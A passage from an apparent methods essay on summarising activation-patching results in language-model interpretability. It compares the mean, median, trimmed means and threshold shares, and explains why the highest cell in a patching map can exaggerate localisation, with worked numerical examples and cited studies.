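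Weighting the prompts by their gaps also preserves the inequality, as long as every gap is positive and each prompt has the same weight in every cell. The size-weighted mean in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* doesn't meet the second condition, because its weights come from the restorations themselves. A single cell can therefore have a higher size-weighted mean than the per-prompt peaks. For example, if one cell has restorations of 1 and 0 in two prompts, and another has 0 and 0.5, the size-weighted mean is 1 for the first cell but 1.25 / 1.5 = 0.83 for the two peaks, 1 and 0.5.

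### What the mean estimates

The argument for the mean is that it estimates what most studies want to know, which is a component's average effect. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) treat a component's importance in a circuit as its expected effect over the whole distribution of inputs and corruptions that represent a behaviour. Researchers can't measure that whole distribution, so they usually estimate the expected effect with the mean over a sample of prompt pairs, though Méloux and colleagues note that other ways of aggregating are possible. If the target is the average effect, a median estimates something else, and the two won't converge with more prompts unless the distribution of effects is symmetric.

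The mean uses the size of every value, which makes it efficient when outliers are rare. If restorations at a cell follow a normal distribution, the median needs about 57% more prompts than the mean for the same precision. When outliers are frequent, the median can need fewer.

Means are also easy to combine. If 60 prompts from one template average 0.5 and 40 from another average 0.3, the mean over all 100 is 0.42. Two medians can't be combined this way without the original values. The mean difference between two cells also equals the difference between their means, but this doesn't always hold for medians. In the five-prompt table, the restoration at A minus the restoration at B averages 0, which is the difference between the two means. The median of those differences is 0.1, although A and B have the same median.

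The mean uses every value, so one extreme value can dominate the result. In patching, the usual cause is a small gap, but the problem also occurs in other fields. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) studies how researchers summarise the performance of game-playing agents across many Atari games. The scores use a scale much like the one for restoration, where 0 is random play and 1 is an average human. In one comparison over 55 games, two agents scored above 50 on the game James Bond. One such score adds more than 0.9 to an agent's mean, while playing all 55 games at human level would give a mean of 1.

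A single prompt can distort the mean more when the sample is small. *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability* (2026) draws mean maps for GPT-2 small from eight examples for each kind of corruption, so each example contributes an eighth of every cell's value. If seven examples showed no effect in a cell and one showed an effect of 4 logits, the map would show 0.5. The paper maps each kind of corruption separately, which avoids blending two different patterns. Swapping names puts the positive effects at early tokens and at the last two. Changing the order of the names shifts strong effects towards the middle and produces a band of negative ones.

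Negative effects can also cancel positive ones. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) reports single-layer patching effects as a mean and a standard deviation across queries. In LLaMA-2 13B the mean is close to zero at every depth. In another model it has the expected sign but is small, with a standard deviation of 0.96, and the paper concludes that this doesn't support a localised site. That conclusion is right for the average, but a standard deviation of 0.96 is almost the whole distance from no restoration to full restoration, so some queries must have shown large changes. Nearly the same mean and standard deviation could come from half the queries moving up by 1 and half moving down by 1, which would be a finding about the model, or from a few extreme ratios among many zeros, which would be an artefact of the scale.

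If the researcher can name the groups in advance, the simplest remedy is to compute a separate mean for each. Pradhan and Goley plot restoration curves for nine combinations of subject area and type of presentation in a Qwen model, with 224 conditions in each. In all nine, influence passes from the presentation's tokens to the output position at similar depths, around layers 46 to 52. But when the presentation describes a specious method, restoring the tokens of that description pushes the model's estimate away from the clean one, most strongly in public health, while restoring the statistics that follow moves it closer. Pradhan and Goley attribute this reversal to how they divided the text, which splits one linguistic unit in two. Averaging all nine curves into one would have weakened the reversal and made it harder to notice that the regions were badly drawn.

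### What the median describes

The median resists outliers about as well as any summary can. Nearly half of the prompts can have absurd values without moving the median outside the range of the others. In the earlier example with one tiny gap, the median matched three of the four prompts. The median is also easy to interpret, because a value of 0.5 at a cell means that at least half of the prompts recover half of the gap or more there.

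The same resistance makes it blind to anything that happens in fewer than half of the prompts. Suppose that a cell restores 0.9 in some prompts and nothing in the rest:

| Prompts with the effect, out of 100 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 49 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 51 | 0.46 | 0.9 |
| 80 | 0.72 | 0.9 |

Between the second and third rows, two prompts move from one group to the other, which changes the mean by 0.02 and the median by 0.9. When prompts fall into two groups of similar size, the median mostly reflects which group is larger, and that often depends only on how many names the researcher wrote for each template. The mean is steadier, but it isn't typical of any prompt, since none has a restoration near 0.44.

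Some patching effects occur in only a minority of prompts, as with "Windows Media Player" and the other exceptions in GPT-2 XL. If a fifth of all subjects had their decisive token at the start, a median map could show no effect at the first subject token, and a reader would conclude that only the last token mattered.

A map of medians can also show a pattern that appears in no single prompt, because the researcher computes each cell's median separately and neighbouring cells can take their values from different prompts. In the five-prompt table, the median at A comes from prompt 3, the median at B from prompt 4, and the median at C from prompts 1 and 2. All three medians are 0.20, so the map is flat, even though every prompt has a cell at 0.8 or 0.9.

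The median can also overstate how consistently patching works. Consider three prompts with restorations of (0, 0.8, 0.8), (0.8, 0, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.8, 0) across three cells. Each prompt has one cell where patching does nothing, but the median map is 0.8 everywhere, which suggests that any of the three cells can restore the behaviour. The mean map is 0.53 everywhere, so it doesn't match any prompt either, but its lower value is at least a hint of the failures.

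Agarwal and colleagues point out that zero scores on nearly half of the games leave the median unchanged, and that it depends on the size of at most two scores. The median was also imprecise on a benchmark of 26 games, where it took about 100 training runs to show that one agent was 10% better than another. The sample median was biased as well. One agent's expected median differed by 0.03 between 5 runs and 100, about a third of its reported advantage over a rival.

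The median's bias in the game results arises because each game's score is itself a noisy average over training runs. Patching a fixed pair of prompts gives essentially the same result every time, so the bias should be small for patching unless the corruption is random noise. The median's insensitivity to nearly half of the values applies fully to patching.

### Trimmed means, quantile maps and shares

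A trimmed mean is a compromise between the mean and the median. The researcher sorts the values at a cell, drops a fixed fraction from each end and averages the rest. Dropping nothing gives the ordinary mean, and dropping almost 50% from each end gives the median. Agarwal and colleagues recommend dropping 25% from each end, which gives the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half. In their tests, the interquartile mean needed far fewer runs than the median to detect the same improvement. Unlike the median, it also fell sharply when nearly half of the scores were zero.

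In the five-prompt table, dropping the highest and lowest value at each cell gives a mean of 0.37 for A and B and 0.23 for C. In the example with the tiny gap, the interquartile mean is 0.5. Trimming therefore removes the outlier and still separates A and B from C, but it also removes rare effects that are real. If a cell restores everything in 20% of the prompts and nothing in the others, its interquartile mean is 0, because all the successes lie in the top quarter. At 40%, the interquartile mean is 0.30 and the ordinary mean is 0.40. Trimming is suitable when extreme values come from bad denominators. If they might come from a different mechanism, the researcher should look at those prompts before removing them.

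Robust summaries also don't correct an error that affects every prompt. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, patching StableLM-2 1.6B produced full recovery or more at every layer, including the earliest, with a mean of 1.38 on control items. The paper traces this to an indexing mismatch in the code, which inserted a nearly final state whichever layer the researchers chose. Medians and trimmed means of those values would presumably have been just as high, but the shape of the map revealed the error.

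Quantile maps keep more of the distribution. The researcher prints one map for the 25th percentile of each cell, one for the median and one for the 75th:

| | Cell A | Cell B | Cell C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Median | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 75th percentile | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The top and middle rows are nearly flat, but the 75th percentile highlights A and B, which matter in two out of five prompts. It doesn't highlight C, which matters in one. Unlike with per-prompt peaks, each number still belongs to a fixed cell. However, each cell's percentile again comes from its own prompts, so the maps don't show that A and B are never bright together, though a scatter plot of A against B would.

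Taking this further leads to the share above a threshold, computed for every threshold at once. Agarwal and colleagues plot exactly this curve for their agents and call it a score distribution. One outlier among N values can move it by at most 1/N at any point, and a reader can recover the other summaries from it. The median is where the curve crosses 50%. If no values are negative, the mean is the area under it. For cell A, all the values are above thresholds below 0.1, three in five are above thresholds from 0.1 to 0.2, two in five from 0.2 to 0.8, and one in five from 0.8 to 0.9. The area is

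0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.42

which is the mean in the table. With negative restorations, the reader also has to subtract the matching area to the left of zero. A paper can't print such a curve for 480 cells, but it can print one for each of the two or three cells that it discusses.

When the outcome is yes or no, it is common to report the share of cases that pass a single threshold. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) studies how a reasoning phase before the answer affects whether models follow instructions. It has 215 cases in which a constraint flipped from satisfied to violated. For each layer and component, it patches the run, has the model generate a complete new answer, and uses an automatic checker to test whether the answer now meets the constraint. The restoration rate is the fraction of cases that pass. This measures what a user would see, whereas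 most patching scores measure only the next token. It also takes a lot of compute, since each patched run can generate 4,096 tokens.

*Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) reports the share of triplets in which the same-author text still gets the higher score after patching a layer. Each triplet contains a text, another by the same author and one by someone else, and the share includes only triplets that the clean model ranks correctly. All the main figures use this measure. The normalised restoration is in the appendix because some of the paper's scoring functions produce very compressed scores, which leave only small gaps between the two candidate texts.

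A patch that does nothing has a restoration of zero, but on such a share it gets whatever the corrupted run already had, and chance is 0.5. If the corrupted model ranks 60% of the triplets correctly, a patched share of 65% is a small effect, though it could be mistaken for a large restoration on a heat map with a scale from 0 to 1. A share also counts a prompt that barely passes the threshold the same as one that recovers completely. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.85 in the five-prompt table changes the share at A from 40% to 20%, so a researcher who picks the threshold after seeing the map can partly choose the result.

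### A mean of 0.207 and a median of zero

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports all three kinds of number for the same experiment. The paper studies function vectors, which are directions that a researcher computes from a model's states on worked examples of a task, such as giving the plural of a word, and then adds to the model's states to make it perform the task. The study covers twelve tasks with eight templates each, in six models. In the patching experiment, one run uses a vector from the right template and the other uses a vector from a wrong one, and Nadaf patches the residual stream between them one layer at a time. The score is the fraction of outputs that are correct after the patch, not a normalised restoration.

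For the base version of Gemma-2, the summary table gives a mean of 0.207 and a median of 0.000 over 60 cases, with five template pairs for each of 12 tasks. According to the caption, these figures cover all combinations of case and layer, although it also refers to a maximum over layers for each case. An appendix table gives the maximum over layers for each task. These maxima are at least 0.99 on three tasks, between 0.47 and 0.93 on six, and practically zero on the other three, averaging about 0.60.

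The mean is the expected share of correct outputs for a task and layer picked at random, about one in five. The median is zero, so at least half of the task-layer combinations produced no correct outputs. Three of the twelve tasks showed no recovery at any layer, but they account for only a quarter of the combinations. The remaining zeros must come from layers that didn't work in the other nine tasks, where, according to the appendix, some layer restored a good part of the answers.

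None of these figures is a mean or median at a single cell. The first two pool all the layers, so they are poor evidence for or against localisation. This version of Gemma-2 has 42 layers. If every case had perfect recovery at the same layer and none elsewhere, localisation would be as sharp as possible, but the mean would be only 1/42, or 0.024, and the median 0. If recovery were perfect at 30 layers and zero at the other 12, the mean would be 0.71 and the median 1, even though recovery would be much less localised.

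Nadaf's comparison between model families has this problem. The two Llama models have mean recoveries of 0.275 and 0.295, compared with 0.101 for the instruction-tuned Gemma. Nadaf takes this as consistent with Llama concentrating the effect at discrete layers and Gemma spreading it out. But a mean over layers rises when patching works at more layers, so a higher mean would, if anything, suggest a less concentrated effect. Recovery at each layer, averaged over cases, would show how concentrated the effect is in each model.

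All 34 intermediate values in the appendix table are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests 15 test examples per case instead of the stated 50. It also suggests that each entry is the maximum over template pairs as well as layers, since averages over five pairs would be unlikely to all be multiples of one fifteenth. If so, "perfect recovery" on a task means that one layer restored every output for at least one pair of templates.

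### When the choice changes the circuit

Few studies directly compare the mean and median on the same data. In the best available comparison, Méloux and colleagues extracted circuits from three small models twice, once using the sum of each edge's scores over the prompts, which ranks edges exactly as the mean does, and once using the median.

These scores are for edges, which are connections between two components, such as from the MLP in layer 9 to the MLP in layer 10. Edges have no token position, so the scores don't form a layer-by-position map. Méloux and colleagues estimated them with EAP-IG, a gradient-based method that approximates the effect of patching an edge without running the patch. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), which introduced EAP-IG, treats scores from real activation patching as the ground truth and found that they sometimes still produce better circuits than EAP-IG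 does.

The comparison uses two tasks: completing sentences like the one about John and Mary, known as indirect object identification, and choosing a singular or plural verb. Méloux and colleagues measure agreement with the Jaccard overlap, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. The number of shared edges in this table follows from the overlap and the two sizes:

| Model | Task | Edges, sum | Edges, median | Overlap | Shared edges | Circuit error, both |
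|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Indirect object | 7 | 6 | 0.182 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Verb agreement | 25 | 21 | 0.840 | 21 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Indirect object | 7 | 11 | 0.385 | 5 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Verb agreement | 26 | 24 | 0.923 | 24 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 small | Indirect object | 20 | 20 | 1.000 | 20 | 0.11 |
| GPT-2 small | Verb agreement | 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 1 | 0.06 |

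In the instruction-tuned Llama, the two circuits for indirect objects have 7 and 6 edges and share only 2, so a researcher would describe the mechanism quite differently depending on the setting. For verb agreement, however, the median removes only 4 of the 25 edges and adds none. In GPT-2 small, the choice makes no difference.

The last column is a reason not to read too much into the disagreement. It gives the circuit error, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit's output differs from the full model's. Both Llama circuits for indirect objects have an error of 69%, so the disagreement is between two poor accounts of the behaviour. In GPT-2 small, where the circuits mostly work, they are identical. The two-edge overlap also depends on a cut-off, because each edge is either in the circuit or out of it. A small change in score can push an edge out of a seven-edge circuit, but would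 barely alter a colour in a heat map. Naming a single best cell in a patching study is unstable in the same way.

Méloux and colleagues also obtained exactly the same six-edge circuit without the median, by summing the scores and replacing each state with its average for that position instead of the corrupted prompt's state.

Their most striking example is an overlap of only 0.086 in the instruction-tuned Llama, on a third task where the model has to continue a date range with a later year. But that comparison switches both from sum to median and from replacing states with averages to replacing them with states from the corrupted prompt. On its own, it can't show how much of the low overlap is due to the median.

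The published circuit sizes give a partial answer. The circuit with neither change has 28 edges and the circuit with both has 10, so their overlap of 0.086 means they share 3 edges. Changing only the replacement states gives a 16-edge circuit whose overlap with the original is 0.571, so all 16 edges must be among the original 28. The 10-edge median circuit shares only 3 edges with those 28, so it shares at most 3 with the 16. Switching from sum to median alone therefore leaves an overlap of at most 3/23, or 0.13. Each of these circuits disagrees with the full model on only 20% of the prompts, so they are not both failures.

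## Why the highest cell can exaggerate localisation

Researchers often support a localisation claim with the highest value in a map, but that value can mislead in four ways, each of which needs its own check. The highest of hundreds of cells is likely to be high partly by chance. Readers may mistake a peak from one prompt for the effect of a fixed cell. Some cells reach 1 regardless of how the model works. Finally, many other cells in the map may be as high as the peak.

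### The highest of many noisy cells

Suppose that no cell in a map has any effect and that the measured restorations are independent normal noise with mean zero and standard deviation s. The highest of K such cells will still nearly always be well above zero. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), on false positives in AI-assisted science, derives this from a simple fact: the highest value is at most t only if all K values are. The probability of that is

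P(highest ≤ t) = Φ(t / s)^K

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal value is at most x. A map with 24 layers and 15 positions has 360 cells. If s is 0.1, a single cell stays below 0.2 with a probability of 97.7%, but the chance that all 360 do is about 1 in 4,000.

The expected height of the highest cell has a simple upper bound:

E[highest] ≤ s × √(2 ln K)

To derive the bound, take any positive number λ. The exponential of λ times the highest value can't exceed the sum of the exponentials of λ times each value, and each term of that sum has mean exp(λ²s²/2). Taking logarithms gives E[highest] ≤ (ln K) / λ + λs² / 2, which is smallest when λ = √(2 ln K) / s. The bound also holds for correlated cells, because no step requires independence.

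For the 360 cells, the bound is 0.1 × √(2 × 5.89) = 0.34, and the expected value is about 0.29. The expected value is proportional to s but depends only weakly on the number of cells. Doubling the map to 720 cells raises it only to 0.31.

With 100 prompts, the result depends heavily on whether we take the peak before or after averaging. Averaging the prompts' individual peaks still gives 0.29, because every peak is too high by about that much. Adding prompts narrows the error bar without reducing this bias. The peaks vary by about 0.04 from prompt to prompt, so their average has a standard error of 0.004, and a paper could report 0.29 with a tiny error bar for an effect that doesn't exist. Averaging the maps first reduces the noise in each cell from 0.1 to 0.01, so the expected peak of the mean map is only 0.03.

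The bias is much smaller when one cell clearly stands out. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on choosing the best option in a randomised experiment, shows that with two groups the higher sample mean overestimates the higher true mean on average. For two cells with the same true restoration and s = 0.1, the overestimate is s / √π, or 0.056. If one cell's true restoration is 0.3 higher than the other's, the overestimate is less than 0.001. A peak of 0.9 therefore needs almost no correction when every other cell is near zero, but a peak of 0.35 among many cells at 0.2 needs to be corrected.

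*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) measured this effect in the language model Mistral-7B. The study searches 1,024 attention heads for ones where the distances between demographic groups match how differently those groups answer opinion surveys. It scores heads by rank correlation rather than restoration, but the search is similar. Robbani shuffled the group labels to destroy any real match and recorded the best head's score each time. In 5% of shuffles, that score still exceeded a threshold that ranged from 0.34 to 0.46, depending on the type of group.

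With the correct labels, the best head for groups defined by age and party scored 0.74, but estimates from data not used to select it were 0.59 to 0.63. For race and religion, the score fell from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32. The strongest result shrank by 15–20% and the weakest by 29–53%.

Correlation between neighbouring cells lowers the expected peak, because the maximum is effectively taken over fewer independent values. If the 24 layers at each position fall into blocks of four with identical values, the map has only 90 distinct values, and the expected peak drops from 0.29 to 0.25. If all the layers at a position are identical, 15 values remain and it drops to 0.17. If the noise moves the whole map up and down together, no cell is higher than the others and the expected peak is zero.

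Correlated noise looks more like a real finding than independent noise does, because a high value that arises by chance in one layer comes with high values in the layers around it. A reader may take the resulting bright band as confirmation. Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *One Mistake, Three Layers*, studied this with probes, small classifiers trained to read information from a layer's states. They generated artificial data with 65 stages and added a weak signal from stage 20 onwards. Their rule dated the signal to the first of three consecutive stages above a noise threshold. When the noise was independent between stages, the rule was two stages late. When the noise in neighbouring stages had a correlation of 0.9, the rule placed the signal at stage 1.

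Rahimimovassagh and colleagues then shuffled the labels in real data from a 48-layer protein model to remove any signal. The three-stage rule still detected a signal in 12–17% of the curves, compared with 4–7% for a five-stage rule and a target of 5%. Residual-stream patching maps have the same kind of dependence between layers as these probe scores, so three bright layers in a row are weaker evidence than they appear.

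### One prompt's peak read as a fixed cell's effect

Patching with a fixed corrupted prompt has almost no measurement noise. If one prompt's peak is 0.29, restoring that state recovers 29% of the gap for that prompt, and the number needs no correction.

It is a mistake to read the peak as that cell's effect on prompts in general. The calculation for 360 cells still applies, but s now measures how much a cell's true effect varies between prompts. If every cell has small effects that vary between prompts and average zero, each prompt will still have a real peak of about 0.29 in some cell. The five-prompt table in the previous section has the same problem on a larger scale.

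A mean map also contains this kind of noise, because another sample of prompts would give different means. Suppose restorations vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3 and the study has 25 prompts. Each cell's mean then has a standard error of 0.06. If none of the map's 360 cells had any average effect, the highest mean would still be about 0.18.

If the highest cell's value changes when the researcher reruns the same prompt pair, it contains measurement noise. If the value stays the same on that pair but falls when the researcher patches the same cell in other prompts, the effect is real but specific to the first prompt.

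Repeated runs can differ if the hardware changes. In *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how models choose which software tool to call. They reran eight patching measurements on different hardware because the original outputs were missing. Five results matched the reported effect to within 0.05 logits and a sixth to within 0.25. The other two were off by 0.4; for one small model, the effect was 2.0 instead of 1.6. The layer with the largest effect also shifted by up to two positions.

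When the corruption is random noise, each draw gives a different restoration. Meng and colleagues averaged ten draws per statement. If the restoration at a cell varies between draws with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of ten has a standard error of 0.3 / √10 = 0.095, almost exactly the s of the example. The peak is then too high even for that one prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda add that this type of corruption is highly sensitive to the noise level, and that with slightly weaker noise the model can still give the right answer. Using the same draws for every cell helps somewhat, because errors shared by all cells don't favour any one of them, and swapping tokens instead of adding noise avoids the problem.

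### Peaks that the set-up guarantees

In a residual-stream map, patching either the embedding of the only changed token or the final position after the last layer always gives a restoration of 1. This would be true even in a network with random weights, as long as the gap wasn't zero, so the maximum over the whole map is uninformative.

In the best-known averaged map, which Meng and colleagues made for GPT-2 XL, the highest value is the guaranteed one at the final token. It lies in the late region, whose strength they call unsurprising. Reporting only the highest cell would have missed the early region that made the paper famous.

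Cells near the guaranteed ones also tend to be high. Wu, Wang and colleagues took pairs of requests that need different tools and copied the residual stream at the final token from one run into the other. The table gives the average restoration over 16 to 24 pairs per model, at similar relative depths:

| Approximate depth | 40% | 50% | 60% | 65% | 70% | 80% | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
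| Gemma 3 4B | −0.02 | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.12 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

All three curves rise to the end, so the peak falls at the last layer the researcher includes. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) ranks candidate sites by their effect but limits the site at the response position to a relative depth of 0.90, which excludes the last four layers of a 36-layer model. This removes the cell whose large effect is guaranteed, but on curves like these the last remaining layer would still have the largest effect. Researchers can test for this by shortening the search range and checking whether the peak moves with its edge.

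The steep parts of such a curve are more informative than its height. In Qwen, restoration rises from 0.14 at layer 21 to 0.69 at layer 23. Much of the information about the tool therefore reaches the final token around these layers. In later layers, a patch may only copy a finished answer. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), which studies how attention makes a hidden variable available to the answer, found that patches from layer 51 onwards made the model output the other prompt's symbol without transferring the variable itself.

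The guaranteed value of 1 is still useful for checking the code, because any other result means the patch isn't doing what the researcher intended.

Some cells can also be zero by construction. In the last layer of a standard model, states at positions before the final one can't affect the next token. Some architectures have many more such cells. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* points out that the last 18 of the 42 layers in Gemma-4-E4B-it reuse keys and values from earlier layers. Attention reads other positions through these vectors, so states at non-final positions from layer 23 onwards can't affect the next token either. For a 15-token prompt, 266 of the 630 cells must therefore be zero. If a paper reported that only a small share of such a map was bright, much of the apparent localisation would come from the architecture.

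Attention and MLP outputs have no guaranteed peak at the end, because each is only one part of a sum:

final state = state before the last layer + attention output + MLP output

Restoring the MLP output alone leaves the other two terms corrupted. At the final token in the last layer, where restoring the whole state gives 1.00, Wu, Wang and colleagues measured −0.24 for the MLP output in both Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, and at most 0.04 for the attention output. The MLP value is negative because the last MLP usually lowers the score of whichever tool is ahead. The copied output comes from the other request, so it lowers the score of that request's tool, which is already behind, and the gap between the two tools grows.

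Maps of attention and MLP outputs can still contain cells that are almost trivial. Replacing either output in Qwen's first layer, at every token that differed between the requests, moved the score 99% of the way to the other request's score. In Gemma, the same replacement moved it 1% of the way for attention and 34% for the MLP. Wu, Wang and colleagues don't use the Qwen values to locate the choice of tool, because the patch replaces nearly the whole request. A search for the highest cell would have picked one of these values and missed the attention output at the final token in layer 24, which is much more informative despite its lower restoration of 0.41.

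### Height and concentration

After the researcher has removed noise and guaranteed cells, a high peak still doesn't show that the effect is concentrated. Take three invented maps with 360 cells each:

| | Bright cells | Other cells | Peak | Cells within 90% of the peak | Separate bright groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | One cell at 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Map 2 | Eight neighbouring layers at 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 8 | 1 |
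| Map 3 | Two cells at 0.9, far apart | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2 | 2 |

The three maps differ in how many cells reach at least 90% of the peak, which here means 0.81 or more. Counting the connected groups these cells form also distinguishes a plateau from several separate sites. A count at 50% of the peak is worth reporting too, because the 90% threshold excludes a broad region at 0.7.

Another common measure is the effective number of cells, (ΣR)² / ΣR². If k cells have the same restoration and all the others are zero, the measure equals k. But it is very sensitive to a faint background. In map 1, the 359 cells at 0.1 raise it from 1 to 308, although most people would call that map localised. Setting cells below half the peak to zero before computing the measure solves this.

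The 90% count depends on the peak and so inherits its noise. If one lucky cell on the plateau in map 2 rises from 0.9 to 1.05, the threshold moves to 0.945 and the count falls from eight to one. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in a related measure for a single curve across layers. They report the first layer that reaches 90% of the gain between the first layer's value M₀ and the maximum:

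first layer ℓ with M(ℓ) ≥ M₀ + 0.9 × (max M − M₀)

When a curve rises and then stays flat, this is usually more meaningful than the peak layer because it marks where the rise is nearly complete. It doesn't show how long the plateau lasts.

*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) swaps names in a prompt, copies the clean states of the name tokens back, and measures how far the model's preference for the correct description returns. Restoration plateaus between layer 12 (0.93) and layer 15 (0.90), then falls to 0.56 at layer 16, 0.17 at layer 20 and zero at layer 24. On a second set of prompts, the values at layers 12 and 15 are 0.87 and 0.86. A difference of 0.03 is too small to justify naming layer 12 as the site. The important result is the fall after layer 15. The model moves information from the names to other tokens in layers 13 to 16, so restoring the names works well until that transfer is under way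 and fails once it is over.

If a plateau is completely flat, the peak layer is arbitrary. Jiang (2026) notes in *Refit the Probe* that when probes reach their maximum accuracy in several layers, the "best layer" depends on how the code breaks ties. Many programs return the first of several equal values, so they would report a plateau from layer 3 to layer 20 as a peak at layer 3.

Two bright cells may belong to the same route through the model or to different ones. A researcher can test this by restoring the earlier cell while holding the later one at its corrupted value. If the behaviour no longer returns, the earlier cell acts through the later one. If it still returns, the earlier cell has another route to the output.

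### Redundant routes in factual recall

The most detailed evidence that one fact can have several routes comes from the search by Hochman and colleagues for the layers that must process a subject. One of their prompts is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German". A matching prompt about Bill Gates leads to "English". Hochman and colleagues proceeded in three steps:

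1. They froze the subject's state at one layer and copied it into all higher layers. The earliest layer at which the model still answered "German" marked the end of the necessary processing. On average this was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B.
2. Starting from the subject's embedding, they sent its state directly to the highest later layer that still allowed the right answer, and filled the skipped layers with states from the Bill Gates prompt. They repeated this from each new layer until the path was complete.
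3. They ran the search again without the upper limit from the first step, so that a path could end in any layer.

The third step found the second, deeper path for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These paths averaged 9.5 layers in Llama, up from about six, and 10.5 in Qwen, up from about eight. They ended around layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. For about a third of the prompts in each model, the early part of one path could be joined to the later part of the other.

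In another test, which is close to ordinary patching, Hochman and colleagues took the subject's state at the end of the first path and inserted it into all later layers, while the earlier layers held states from the other subject. Llama failed to give the right answer for 44.5% of the facts and Qwen for 56.1%. In these cases, other tokens also needed information from earlier layers of the path. When the researchers instead ran the path normally and replaced the subject's state with the other subject's in the layers after the path ended, the models failed more than 99% of the time. The finished state was almost always necessary but often not sufficient, and a single restoration value cannot show both.

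The search was greedy and took the longest possible jump at each step, so it probably missed other paths and underestimated the redundancy. The evidence that several paths exist is stronger than the evidence for exactly where they are, because their depth depends on the method. When the skipped layers received the subject's most recent clean state instead of the other subject's state, the average end point moved from layer 13.9 to 17.7 in Llama and from 18.1 to 20.9 in Qwen.

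Redundancy also makes high restoration a weaker guide to how much damage losing a state would cause. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which are attention heads that take over when another head fails. In one study they cite, backup heads made up for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, a component that contributes 1 logit would appear to contribute only 0.3 when removed.

### What a per-prompt peak can establish

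Per-prompt peaks are the right evidence for the claim that each prompt has some state that alone restores most of the behaviour. Averages hide this when that state's position varies between prompts, sometimes for reasons as trivial as alignment. Suppose one token restores 0.8 of the gap in every prompt, but the alignment puts it at position 5 in half the prompts and position 6 in the rest. If neighbouring tokens have no effect, the mean map has two cells at 0.4, and a reader might conclude that the model spreads the information over two tokens. The per-prompt peaks are all correctly 0.8.

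For this use, the researcher has to exclude the guaranteed cells and compare the peaks with a control chosen by the same search. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* uses two controls that would work here. The first replaces a state with itself, which checks the code because the restoration must be zero. The second adds a random change of the same size as the real patch, which shows how far the score moves when the patch carries no relevant information. The control for a per-prompt peak is the highest value that these random changes reach over the same cells. If that value averages 0.29, a real peak of 0.35 is weak evidence that a single state is sufficient, whereas 0.9 is strong evidence.

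Low peaks are often easier to interpret than high ones, because choosing the highest cell can make a peak look too high but not too low. If the highest of 360 cells restores only 0.2, the researcher can conclude that no single state in the search is enough to restore the behaviour on that prompt.

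## Reading the spread of peak locations

An averaged map can peak at a layer because every prompt peaks there, or because prompts that peak in different places overlap there. Counting how many prompts peak at each layer helps to distinguish these cases, but the count ignores how far each prompt's peak layer exceeds the others.

### From maps to a histogram

Suppose that the prompts fall into two equal groups:

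| | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 15 | Peak layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of the prompts | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Second half | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 15 |
| Mean | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 10 |

The averaged map peaks at layer 10, although no individual prompt peaks there. Layer 10 is still the best layer to patch if the same layer is used for every prompt. But a researcher who saw only the average would probably look for one mechanism at layer 10 and miss the two groups of prompts.

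Computing the distribution takes four steps:

1. Divide each prompt's effects by its gap, with the sign kept, and exclude the cells whose values the set-up guarantees.
2. Reduce each map to one value per layer, either at a fixed token role or by taking the highest value over tokens.
3. Record the layer with the highest value for each prompt.
4. Plot the counts with one bar per layer, directly below the averaged curve and on the same axis. Use a separate colour for each template or prompt type.

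Taking the highest value over tokens can mix two different sites in one histogram, such as an early one at the subject and a late one at the final token. A grid of counts by layer and token role separates them. The histogram also counts every prompt equally, whether its map peaks at 0.9 or is nearly flat at 0.05. A scatter plot of peak layer against peak height, with one dot per prompt, shows which peaks come from flat maps.

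The colours matter when a data set mixes kinds of prompt. In *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule peak in earlier layers, while worked instances of the same rule peak in middle layers. Without colours, a histogram of all three would have two humps, and readers couldn't tell which kinds of prompt produced each one.

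### Peak layers for 652 facts in GPT-J

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) showed early on, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, how much an average can hide. They took 652 facts that the 28-layer model GPT-J completes correctly and, like Meng and colleagues, added noise to the subject's embeddings. They then restored clean MLP outputs in windows of five consecutive layers. At each layer they kept the largest effect over all tokens, which gave one curve per fact.

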